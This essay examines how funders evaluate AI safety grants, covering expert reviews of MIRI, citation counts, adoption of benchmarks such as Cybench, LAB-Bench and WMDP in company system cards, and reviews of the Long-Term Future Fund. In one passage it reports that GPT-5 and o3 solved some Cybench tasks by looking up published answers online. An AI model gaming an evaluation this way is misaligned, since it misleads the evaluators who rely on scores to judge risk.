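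The change owed much to a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outsider had assessed in 2016. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said they were interested in AI safety and were considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. It had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its other advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. This reasoning follows the approach of hits-based giving, in which one well-informed enthusiast can outweigh several indifferent readers.

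How much that review should have counted depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked, and it did not give a number. If ten eminent researchers read an ordinary paper and each has a one in ten chance of loving it, the chance that at least one will love it is 65 per cent. The increase was also partly unrelated to research quality. Open Philanthropy had made more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. In 2019 a committee recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy's view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as before.

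### Counting papers instead

A funder cannot put a dozen reviewers and 100 hours of a programme officer's time into every $500,000 grant, but counting papers and citations takes much less time. In 2020, Riedel and Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors compare organisations. They asked 17 organisations for their papers, searched existing reviews of the field, and took citation counts from Google Scholar. Their main analysis covers about 360 papers, books and reports that these organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. The database also has about 570 other items, such as blog posts and older work, which they collected less systematically.

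Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was motivated by the safety of transformative AI and contributed to it. They excluded anything that would probably have appeared even without safety concerns. This rule addresses the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy in the 2015 grants, though applying it means guessing at the researchers' motives.

When several organisations had supported a paper, each received an equal share of the credit. An organisation's citation total is:

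$$C_o = \sum_{p \in P_o} \frac{c_p}{n_p}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the set of papers linked to organisation *o*, *c<sub>p</sub>* is the number of citations of paper *p*, and *n<sub>p</sub>* is the number of organisations linked to it. If a paper has 90 citations and is linked to three organisations, each is credited with 30. This equal split is also the Shapley split if the paper needed all three organisations. It is badly wrong if one did nearly all the work and another only paid for a plane ticket, and Riedel and Deibel acknowledged that they had no practical way to tell these cases apart.

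Their counts of technical safety research show how much depends on what goes in:

| What they counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With blog posts and other web content included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

A donor could conclude from these figures that technical safety research had shrunk by a third or grown by more than a quarter. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in formal papers, but suggested the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, and delays in learning about recent papers as possible causes. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

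From 2016 to 2021, a writer known as Larks published a yearly review that combined counting AI safety organisations' research with reading it. To help donors choose, Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget, which gives an average return, not a marginal one. One edition singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute as especially productive because its budget was about a tenth of a comparable centre's. Larks rated MIRI well for a different reason. Larks saw its work as a long shot but thought almost nobody could replace it, which a ratio of papers to dollars would not show. Larks admitted to having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and weighed output against resources subjectively. One successor, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, surveys current research but does not mainly aim to direct donations.

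### What citations miss

MIRI's later work shows the most basic problem with counts, which is that they omit unpublished research, whatever its quality. By 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default. Apart from blog posts, its only 2020 papers in the database were ones it had released as preprints several years earlier. One of them, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, had been available since at least 2017. A count for 2020 therefore included old work and missed whatever MIRI was doing at the time, partly with Open Philanthropy's money.

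Forum posts raise a similar difficulty, because Google Scholar does not collect citations for them. Of the 358 web items in the database, 161 came from three forums where AI safety researchers discuss their ideas. Riedel and Deibel suggested using comments and upvotes to find the notable posts, but these measure popularity with a forum's members. In the comments under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the database's creators also agreed that it was unfair to researchers without an organisation. Small safety organisations seemed to do better than large ones, because they were more likely to answer emails.

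Citation counts also favour busy fields. Riedel and Deibel point out that papers on the borders of AI safety, such as those on how deep learning systems work internally, have a wider audience and can dominate the rankings. An evaluator can divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, which also corrects for recent papers having had less time to collect citations. But that average means little in a field like logical uncertainty, where a handful of people write most of the papers.

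In a field that small, researchers can also accumulate many citations by citing one another. If ten groups publish one paper each in turn, and each paper cites all the earlier ones, they collect 45 citations even if nobody outside those groups reads them. This is not necessarily dishonest, since the earlier papers may be the relevant ones. An evaluator could count only citations from outside the groups, but this could penalise researchers for working in a small field.

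Even a citation from an outside user may be unrelated to reducing risk. The 2015 grants produced a method for tracing a model's predictions to its training examples, which could help someone find dangerous behaviour or help a company build a better product. Both users would cite the same paper, as would a critic who thought the method did not work.

### Why funders might count anyway

Counting papers takes little work and other people can check the results, although Riedel and Deibel called the method's drawbacks "massive". The two of them covered 17 organisations and published their data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can repeat its day-long meeting or learn how its advisers would have rated the game theory paper. The Future of Life Institute listed the titles of the 43 papers it counted, so readers could discover that the figure was generous.

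A funder also has less control over how often outside researchers cite its grantees than over expert reviews. It can choose the reviewers, give more weight to the one it finds most convincing, or emphasise a grantee's early contributions when the recent papers are disappointing. Open Philanthropy did versions of all three with MIRI, openly and for defensible reasons, but a less candid funder could do the same to protect a favourite. Citation counts leave less room for this if the funder sets the counting rules before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can pick the most favourable row of a table like the one above.

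More recent work counts publications on a larger scale but has not settled what to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research on new technologies, has published more than one edition of its figures on AI safety. *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of articles, with Carnegie Mellon moving to the top when only highly cited articles count. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the same restriction moves Google to the top, followed by Stanford and MIT. Because the leader changes between editions, the ranking is a poor basis for choosing one grantee over another.

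Cheap AI models may narrow the cost gap between counting and reading. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used Anthropic's AI model to go through close to 4,000 papers. The project started from 350 papers and followed citations to find more, so it favours work connected to the starting set and underrepresents blog posts. Its creator thinks most of the papers are not substantive, because academics write them to earn citations and good jobs rather than to prevent a catastrophe. This is an impression, but if it is even roughly right, a paper count consists mostly of work that a safety funder does not want. Publication lists for fellowships such as MATS have the same weakness.

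### Paper counts when AI helps to write the papers

AI has also made papers easier to produce. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and limited each author to five submissions. The public list for 2027 still has 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number.

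STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* also reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, reached 60,000 for the 2027 edition, up from 20,000 the year before and 12,000 the year before that. AI may not account for all of this growth, but the STOC organisers attribute their own problem to AI. They say AI tools make it much easier to write papers that advance or even solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

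Some of these papers are therefore valuable, but the link between a paper and the work of the person a funder supported has weakened. If a programme's grantees publish twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2024, the funder may have chosen better people, or the same people may have better software. Comparing them with similar researchers in the same year would help to separate these explanations. Citation counts need the same correction, because each additional paper cites other papers.

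Expert review has the same problem. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its outside readers how long a graduate student would need to reach a similar result, and the answer now depends on which AI model the student has. The volume of papers also takes up reviewers' time. For 2027, STOC requires every submission to come with a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work and how it improves on earlier research. Funders could ask their grantees for the same, which would at least show whether a grant had produced a researcher who understands the problem, in addition to a paper about it.

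## Benchmarks and software that AI laboratories adopted

Benchmarks and software tools can leave more direct evidence of a grant's outcomes than papers and citations, which show that other researchers noticed the work. AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks, so an evaluator can sometimes trace a grant to the testing of a particular model.

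AI companies adopt benchmarks to different degrees. A company may cite a benchmark in a policy, run it once, report it regularly in system cards, use the score in a release decision, or change a model or policy because of it. The first few uses are the easiest to document, but the last two would bring most of the safety benefit.

### The 2023 call for benchmarks

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of language-model agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Experts disagreed about whether such agents would soon outperform people at almost all work. Open Philanthropy thought existing tests could not settle the question, because most consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot. It wanted benchmarks on which a high score should make sceptics take extreme risks more seriously and a low score should reassure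 people who expected a catastrophe soon.

The call set three main criteria. A benchmark needed construct validity, meaning that its score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Its hardest tasks had to be consequential, ideally work that would take a professional several hours. Scores also had to rise gradually as models improved, rather than jump from failure to success. To get these qualities, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up automatic scoring, exact reproducibility and low cost. It ruled out plain question-and-answer tests, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and projects that mainly aimed to build better agents.

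Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million, and had funded $25 million when it announced in July 2024 that the call was closed. Ten of the grants, which Open Philanthropy describes on separate pages, add up to $14.7 million:

| Recipient | Grant | What the benchmark was to test |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Hacking |
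| New York University | $2,077,350 | Hacking |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research |
| Princeton University | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| University of Illinois Foundation | $800,000 | Hacking |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Office work on the web |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science |
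| Straumli | $400,000 | Hacking |

Five of the ten, worth $7.9 million, were for cybersecurity. This overlap protected the programme against the failure of any one team, but it also means the teams could partly replace one another.

Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a follow-up call from February 2025, says that governments had already used two benchmarks from the first call, Stanford's Cybench and FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, to test new models. The two grants cost $5.9 million, just under a quarter of the $25 million. Coefficient Giving also said that evaluators had used other tasks privately and that more benchmarks were on the way, so the remaining grants were not necessarily failures.

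### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 puzzles from four professional-level Capture the Flag contests, in which competitors break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text. AI agents attempt the puzzles with access to a command line, and a program checks whether they have found the right string. The researchers rated each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

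The researchers tested eight models on 40 tasks. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven, or 17.5 per cent. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes. The researchers also split the tasks into smaller steps so that agents could earn partial credit, which suited the funder's wish for gradual scores.

The acknowledgements thank Open Philanthropy "for providing funding for this work," but it is less clear how much of the benchmark the grant caused. *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, a record from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, dates the award to July 2024. Zhang and colleagues announced Cybench on 19 August, so they must have done much of the work before the recorded award date, although they may have started because they expected the money. Seventeen of the tasks came from a contest in March 2024, so at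 least that part of the work came after the call opened. Percy Liang, who led the project, had commented on a draft of the call, which suggests he was already interested in the subject. The grant may also have paid for later research, so dividing $2.9 million by 40 tasks would not give a reliable cost per task.

Government testers were among the first users. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*) and later OpenAI's o1. According to Coefficient Giving, both tests used Cybench and LAB-Bench. The US institute's successor, CAISI, ran Cybench on 11 models from four developers. Anthropic made Cybench a regular test, with its own section in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

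The best evidence that Cybench influenced a release is the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It gives the model a score of 53 per cent, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4, a difference of about four tasks. Because the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench, xAI did not believe that it substantially increased cybersecurity risk.

xAI's argument is weak because a model can be behind its best rival and still be dangerous, especially if its safeguards are worse. The argument also stops working once any model gets full marks on a benchmark, because no later model can exceed the frontier and so every one would pass. This had already happened on Cybench, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent when given 30 attempts at each task, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's system card for that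 model.

xAI had also already released Grok 4.20 to the public when it published the card. The card therefore shows how the company explained the release, but cannot show that a higher score would have stopped it.

### LAB-Bench, WMDP and a change to a model

LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure failed or reading a figure in a paper. The parts that xAI runs are multiple-choice, which is close to the question-and-answer format that the 2023 call was meant to avoid.

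xAI reports these tests alongside the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of about 3,600 questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. WMDP had a different funder. In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, granted $190,000 through Manifund to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who used the money to pay consultants to write questions, according to Manifund. Hendrycks has also advised xAI on safety, so the company's use of the benchmark is not fully independent evidence of its quality.

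Grok 4.20 scored 91 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, against a human baseline of 61 per cent. On LAB-Bench, it scored 79 per cent at troubleshooting procedures, matching people, but did worse than people at reading figures. xAI wrote that "in response to these results" it had added filters that block requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. If so, both benchmarks reached the highest degree of adoption, because xAI changed its product in response to their scores.

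There are reasons to doubt this. xAI's risk management framework (xAI, 2025) already described filters for biological and chemical topics in August 2025, eight months before the Grok 4.20 card. The Grok 4.20 results therefore cannot have prompted the filters, though earlier models' scores may have. xAI also seems to have read its figures carelessly. It wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on LAB-Bench's genetic cloning questions, but its table shows 67 per cent for the model and 60 per cent for people.

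xAI once considered giving WMDP a formal role. In a draft policy from February 2025, xAI floated a threshold for the biology questions, with 65 per cent as an example, and noted that GPT-4 had scored 82.2 per cent. The August version still named WMDP and Cybench as tests, but based the release threshold for biology and chemistry on an internal benchmark instead. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The June 2026 policy from xAI (2026) refers to "public and internal benchmarks" for these risks without naming any.

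xAI's move from a WMDP threshold to an internal test made sense in one respect. WMDP measures a model's knowledge, while the internal test measures the answers it gives users, which matter more for a product with safeguards. But outsiders can run WMDP, not the internal test. A funder that counted only mentions in policies would have recorded WMDP as a success in 2025 and missed that xAI had dropped the threshold.

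### Two small software grants

Manifund also counts two software projects among its successes. In July 2023, its regrantors awarded $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. Both worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens, a library for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces people can try to interpret. Neuronpedia became a platform for interpretability research.

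Manifund says that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia, and that Bloom worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for DeepMind's open models. It makes these claims in an appeal for donations and does not say what the two companies use Neuronpedia for, or how often. An acknowledgement in a company's paper, or published company code that depends on the tool, would be better evidence. System cards are less helpful here because these tools are used for research, not for testing a finished model.

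Even if the companies rely on both tools, the small grants deserve only part of the credit. The $2,500 was the first money Neuronpedia received, but the project was then an idea for a game and only later changed direction. Several larger funders followed, including a programme run by OpenAI. The grant may have kept the founder going at a decisive moment, or the founder might have continued without it. Bloom's case is a little clearer, since he had already worked independently for six months and the grant paid for another six. SAE Lens came out of that period, though he might have supported himself another way.

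The evidence for each degree of adoption is as follows:

| Degree | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | WMDP and Cybench in xAI's August 2025 policy | The policy lists both |
| Run or used at least once | LAB-Bench in government tests of two models | Coefficient Giving's account |
| | Neuronpedia and SAE Lens at AI companies | Manifund's account only |
| Reported regularly | Cybench by Anthropic, WMDP by xAI | Several system cards from each company |
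| Used in a release decision | Cybench by xAI for Grok 4.20 | The company's explanation, with no threshold |
| Led to a change | WMDP and LAB-Bench at xAI | The company's statement, but it had described similar filters earlier |

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to "remain relevant for years to come". Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent in February 2026, 18 months after Cybench appeared. If the whole Stanford grant was spent on Cybench, the benchmark cost about $163,000 for each month in which it could still measure progress in the best models.

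On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved all the Cybench tasks that Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity part of its system card. Anthropic released it only to trusted cyber defenders, whereas Opus 4.6 had gone on general release. Both models scored about 100 per cent on Cybench, so their scores could not have been the reason Anthropic treated them differently.

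Companies have since moved to harder tests. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers four tests of cyber capability, but not Cybench. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from July has no Cybench section either. Two of the four tests in Anthropic's card, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to CAISI, the US and UK governments used ExploitBench to test the Chinese model Kimi K3.

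The other two benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench, are nearly saturated but still in use. xAI's August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 has a section on each. Anthropic ran part of LAB-Bench for its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* in 2025, but the table of contents of its September 2026 card lists no section on it. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of five LAB-Bench categories in 2024, within months of the benchmark's release.

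WMDP is also used by researchers on unlearning, who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging its other abilities. Saturation does not make the benchmark less useful to them, because they want a model that starts with a high score so that they can measure how far their method lowers it. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in that field. An evaluator who looked only at system cards would therefore undervalue the $190,000 grant.

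A saturated benchmark can also mislead people. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the released version of Mythos Preview looked similar on tests that were close to saturated, although Mythos was much better at developing attacks. One hope behind the 2023 call was that benchmarks would help sceptics and worried experts to agree, but in this case the tests' low ceilings helped to prolong an argument.

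Models can also solve benchmark tasks by looking up published answers on the internet. CAISI found that GPT-5 had done this three times on Cybench, and OpenAI's o3 once. A related risk is that a model may have seen the questions in training. FutureHouse anticipated this when it announced *LAB-Bench*, and it published 80 per cent of the questions and kept the rest private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones before.

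The Cybench grant still had value, because low scores in 2024 were useful evidence that models could not yet carry out difficult attacks alone. High scores were bound to be harder to interpret because, as Coefficient Giving acknowledged, Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and does not test whether a model can find the rarest and most valuable software flaws. In its follow-up call, Coefficient Giving therefore asked for tests that could "rule in" serious risks as well as rule them out.

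### Convenience, replacement and faster progress

A company may adopt a benchmark because it is easy to run. Cybench, LAB-Bench and WMDP can all be scored automatically, which the 2023 call had been willing to give up. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* page, part of a British government library of tests, shows how to run sections of the benchmark with a single command. Even so, Anthropic ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of constraints on its computing infrastructure. The most realistic benchmark in a programme might involve human participants and cost thousands of dollars per task, in which case few companies would run it. A funder that judged its grants by adoption alone would therefore come to favour tests that are cheap to run.

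Adopters might also have built the same thing themselves. Zhang and colleagues noted that OpenAI and UK AISI already ran Capture the Flag tests but had not released them. UK AISI has been making progressively harder cyber tests since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Cybench probably added little for these two users. Its main contribution was an open test on which anyone could compare models from different companies, as CAISI did with 11 of them. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to users who had no good alternative than to the most famous users.

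The most serious concern is that benchmarks help companies build more powerful systems. Developers improve what they can measure, and a score on a hard task is a convenient target. Open Philanthropy considered this before launching the call and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. FutureHouse, the grantee, aims to build AI systems that can do scientific research, according to Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, and a good biology benchmark could help it do so.

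A forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, raised the same objection to two other grants from the call. The Princeton grant went to a researcher whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents, and the Carnegie Mellon grant went to a co-founder of a company that makes a software-writing agent. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy, the funder, had addressed the issue in a webinar, saying that most of the effort should go into measuring performance rather than improving it. One commenter thought the benchmarks would do little harm, because developers would otherwise aim at comparable ones, and would provide new help in understanding AI progress.

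That reply treats the two effects unequally, because if comparable benchmarks would have existed anyway, they would also have provided much of the same understanding. The reply works best for a benchmark that covers a danger no company has a commercial reason to measure. WMDP fits fairly well, but a test of software engineering does not, because companies already compete to sell coding agents. An evaluator who counted adoption of the Princeton benchmark as a safety outcome would need to explain why it was not mainly a product outcome.

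Defenders of adoption as a measure can answer that every alternative is worse, because adoption is the observable step closest to a safer system. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a test prevented, and a citation shows only that someone mentioned the work. When a company runs a test before releasing a model, the people who decide on the release at least have the results.

This is a good argument for measuring adoption, but only if the evaluator also checks what the adoption led to. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that evaluations took about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, and raised the concern that they would reveal dangerous systems without causing anyone to act. Anthropic's use of Cybench shows how this can happen. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the company's safety policy had no formal threshold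 for cyber risk at the time of Opus 4.6, so even a perfect score triggered nothing automatically. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that once the tests were saturated, Anthropic had in effect gone ahead "on the basis of vibes".

A company can give a benchmark score consequences by deciding in advance what it will do at a given level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a template policy called the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*. The template has a blank for the LAB-Bench score below which a developer will treat a model as safely short of dangerous ability. For comparison, it gives a human expert's score of 79 per cent, which Grok 4.20 later matched. If a developer fills in the blank before testing its next model, an evaluator can check afterwards whether the result changed the developer's decision.

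## The Long-Term Future Fund: outside evaluations of a small-grants fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which ran from 2017 to 2026, mostly made grants too small to justify the scrutiny that MIRI received. Many went to individuals and paid for things like six months of living costs while someone studied machine learning, tuition for a master's degree, or a few thousand dollars of computing time. The fund was part of EA Funds, which collects donations from the public and has managers with relevant expertise distribute them. It could fund anything that might improve the long-term future, so it also supported work on pandemics and forecasting, but in its later years most of its money went to AI.

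*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Asya Bergal, 2023) describes the fund's rapid growth. The fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, when Bergal was its chair. The average grant was then $34,600, and about 40 per cent of the fund's money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, according to the fund. Most managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week.

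Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours evaluating MIRI's research agenda. Spending that long on each of the 263 grants would have taken one person around 13 years. Two outside evaluations of the fund used quicker methods. One relied on internet searches for each grant's results, and the other on a review of how the fund chose its grants.

### What a public search found

Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), evaluated the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time", he looked up each grantee on Google and on two forums popular with the fund's grantees, and contacted hardly anyone. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose the fund had stated or something similarly valuable.

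| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. He also declined to judge people who had shared information with him without expecting an evaluation. The field is so small that anyone who knows enough to judge the work probably knows some of the people doing it.

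Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund gave him the same amount each year, it paid about eight cents a view (Sempere says seven). Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the views cannot all be credited to the fund, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that its value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure.

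The other grant gave $50,000 to the organiser of a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere rated it as successful as expected. The organiser told him that the money had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online. Sempere thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier. Success here meant that the project had survived, and the evidence came mainly from the grantee. Both published examples are successes, so readers cannot see what Sempere counted as a failure.

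### The grants with no information

Sempere described the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than his table suggests. Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, or 48 per cent. Even that figure treats all six grants with very little information as failures. Leaving those six out gives 11 of 17, or 65 per cent. If all six succeeded, the rate rises to 74 per cent. With *q* as the share of the six that succeeded, the formula is:

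$$\text{success rate} = \frac{11 + 6q}{23}$$

Sempere does not explain how he arrived at his range. He may have used the share of the money that went to successful grants, which is 41 per cent and close to the top of the range. Or he may have counted only the six grants that beat expectations, which are 26 per cent of all 23 grants and 35 per cent of the 17 grants with information.

The right value of *q* depends on why the information is missing. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so *q* is probably above zero. It is probably also below the 65 per cent rate of the other grants, because a finished project usually leaves more public evidence than an abandoned one. To use invented numbers, if a search finds 85 per cent of successes and 60 per cent of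 failures, then 13 successes and 10 failures would produce about what Sempere saw, 11 visible successes and six visible failures. The true success rate would be 57 per cent, and two of the six unknown grants would have succeeded.

The grants with unknown outcomes were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest, so they make up a quarter of the grants but more than a third of the money. Measured in dollars, the success rate could be from 41 to 76 per cent. Measured by number of grants, and including the five that Sempere left out, it could be from 39 to 79 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell whether most of the grants succeeded.

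The fund could have narrowed this range. Grantees reported back on their progress, and Sempere suggested using those reports to make such evaluations routine. However, the managers were short of time. One had said he would look closely at a project's results when the same person applied again. He would then have good reason to be careful, because the results would affect a decision. But people whose projects failed are less likely to reapply, so this method would miss many failures.

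Even a complete set of verdicts would be weak evidence of the fund's total impact, because Sempere compared each grant with expectations. A tiny project that went unusually well therefore ranks above a major one that fell slightly short, and one grant could have produced nearly all the good without being in the top class. Sempere found the success rate disappointing but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A reader thought instead that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The table can't resolve this disagreement because it does not record how much good each grant did.

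Sempere also found that people who had already done similar work did significantly better. But they may also have needed the grant least, since someone already making videos or doing research for free might have carried on without the money. A newcomer could therefore be the better grant even with a lower chance of success, and a search for results would not reveal this.

### The case for publishing the verdicts

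Sempere wrote up every grant he assessed and showed this version to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He did not publish it because he assumed that most of the grantees had taken risky bets in good faith, and publicly calling their projects failures could distress them or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also fairly speculative, and any mistake would do the most harm to the grantee concerned.

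These are strong reasons not to publish when the grantee is one person with a $30,000 stipend and the evidence is a brief web search. But publication would have let grantees with unpublished results correct wrong verdicts, other readers point out work that Sempere missed, and donors compare his standards with their own. Open Philanthropy lost the same benefits when it withheld project names from its review of the 2015 grants.

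Asking grantees for consent to publish their evaluations would solve only part of the problem. One 2019 grantee offered to have his made public, but people with good results are more likely to agree, so the published evaluations would make the fund look better than it was. Sempere could have avoided this by publishing totals for each type of grant, such as research, events and training, provided that each group was large enough to hide individuals. In a discussion of his results, he said that individuals had done better than organisations, of which there were few, and that conferences and workshops had generally taken place as planned. The two rounds included only one grant for someone to learn new skills, a type that later became common, so their results are weak evidence about the fund's later work.

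### Judging how the fund made its choices

In 2023, Giving What We Can, a non-profit that advises donors, evaluated several charity evaluators and funds to decide which to rely on. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gives three reasons for recommending the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund attracted high-quality applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them. It had plenty of room for more money, which made it more likely that extra donations would be well spent. Giving What We Can also knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks.

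It also said the fund should answer applicants faster and improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning". It attributed both problems to a surge in applications that the fund struggled to handle. Bergal gives a similar account. The median response took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but a small number of applicants waited much longer. She blamed the fund's structure, which depended on busy people working part-time.

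Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Its researchers asked for information, worked out which questions would decide their recommendation, and discussed those questions with the organisation before answering them. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes this process in more detail for the other catastrophic-risk fund in the round. Townsend read internal documents and the reasoning behind some of the fund's grants, and acknowledged that his team had limited expertise in the area. For one technical grant, he could say only that the argument looked logical and reasonably complete, because he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key facts.

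An evaluator can review a funder's process or its results. Reviewing the process means checking whether the managers looked for good applicants, considered what would happen without the grant, and took the case against it seriously, while reviewing the results means checking what the grantees went on to do. Process reviews have an advantage for hits-based funders, because a few years of grants may contain no hits even if the managers choose well. They are also quicker, because evaluators don't have to wait for the projects to finish. But a careful process can still produce poor grants if the managers are wrong about which research reduces risk. Townsend recognised this when he compared the two funds. He thought Longview's process had less room for improvement, but did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective.

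He was able to check the results of one older Longview grant. Longview had forecast what the grantee would achieve, and public information showed that the grantee had met or exceeded the forecasts. Longview had not comprehensively checked the forecasts itself. None of Giving What We Can's three published reasons for the Long-Term Future Fund is about what past grantees had achieved. One reader who commented on Giving What We Can's announcement pointed out that the fund explained only a tiny minority of its grants and that follow-up evaluations were "essentially absent".

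Unclear or missing reasoning in the grant records therefore also makes results harder to evaluate. Sempere needed the managers' written expectations to judge whether a grant had met them, and he still found some of the managers' reasoning opaque. If managers record only that a grant supports six months of research, almost any activity will meet that expectation. They could quickly add a few sentences on what they hoped for and how likely they thought it was, which would be very hard to reconstruct later.

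Townsend also thought that the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would fund, while Longview's fund was more likely to displace money from other donors. He did not count this against Longview, because the displaced money could go to other good projects. Giving What We Can could not say which fund would make better use of an extra dollar, so it recommended both and split the budget of its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them, without concluding that they were equally good.

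Giving What We Can was not entirely independent of the fund, because it and EA Funds were then part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

### What the fund reported about its grants

Sempere points out that the fund's first two rounds came without informative write-ups, but the payout reports for the next few rounds explained its choices in more detail. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) covers a grant to Ought, a non-profit that tried out ideas for aligning AI in real applications. Ought was limited more by a shortage of people to hire than by a lack of money, but it got almost all its funding from two sources, and the fund wanted to help it find others. Measuring how much extra research the grant produced would therefore not test whether it achieved its purpose.

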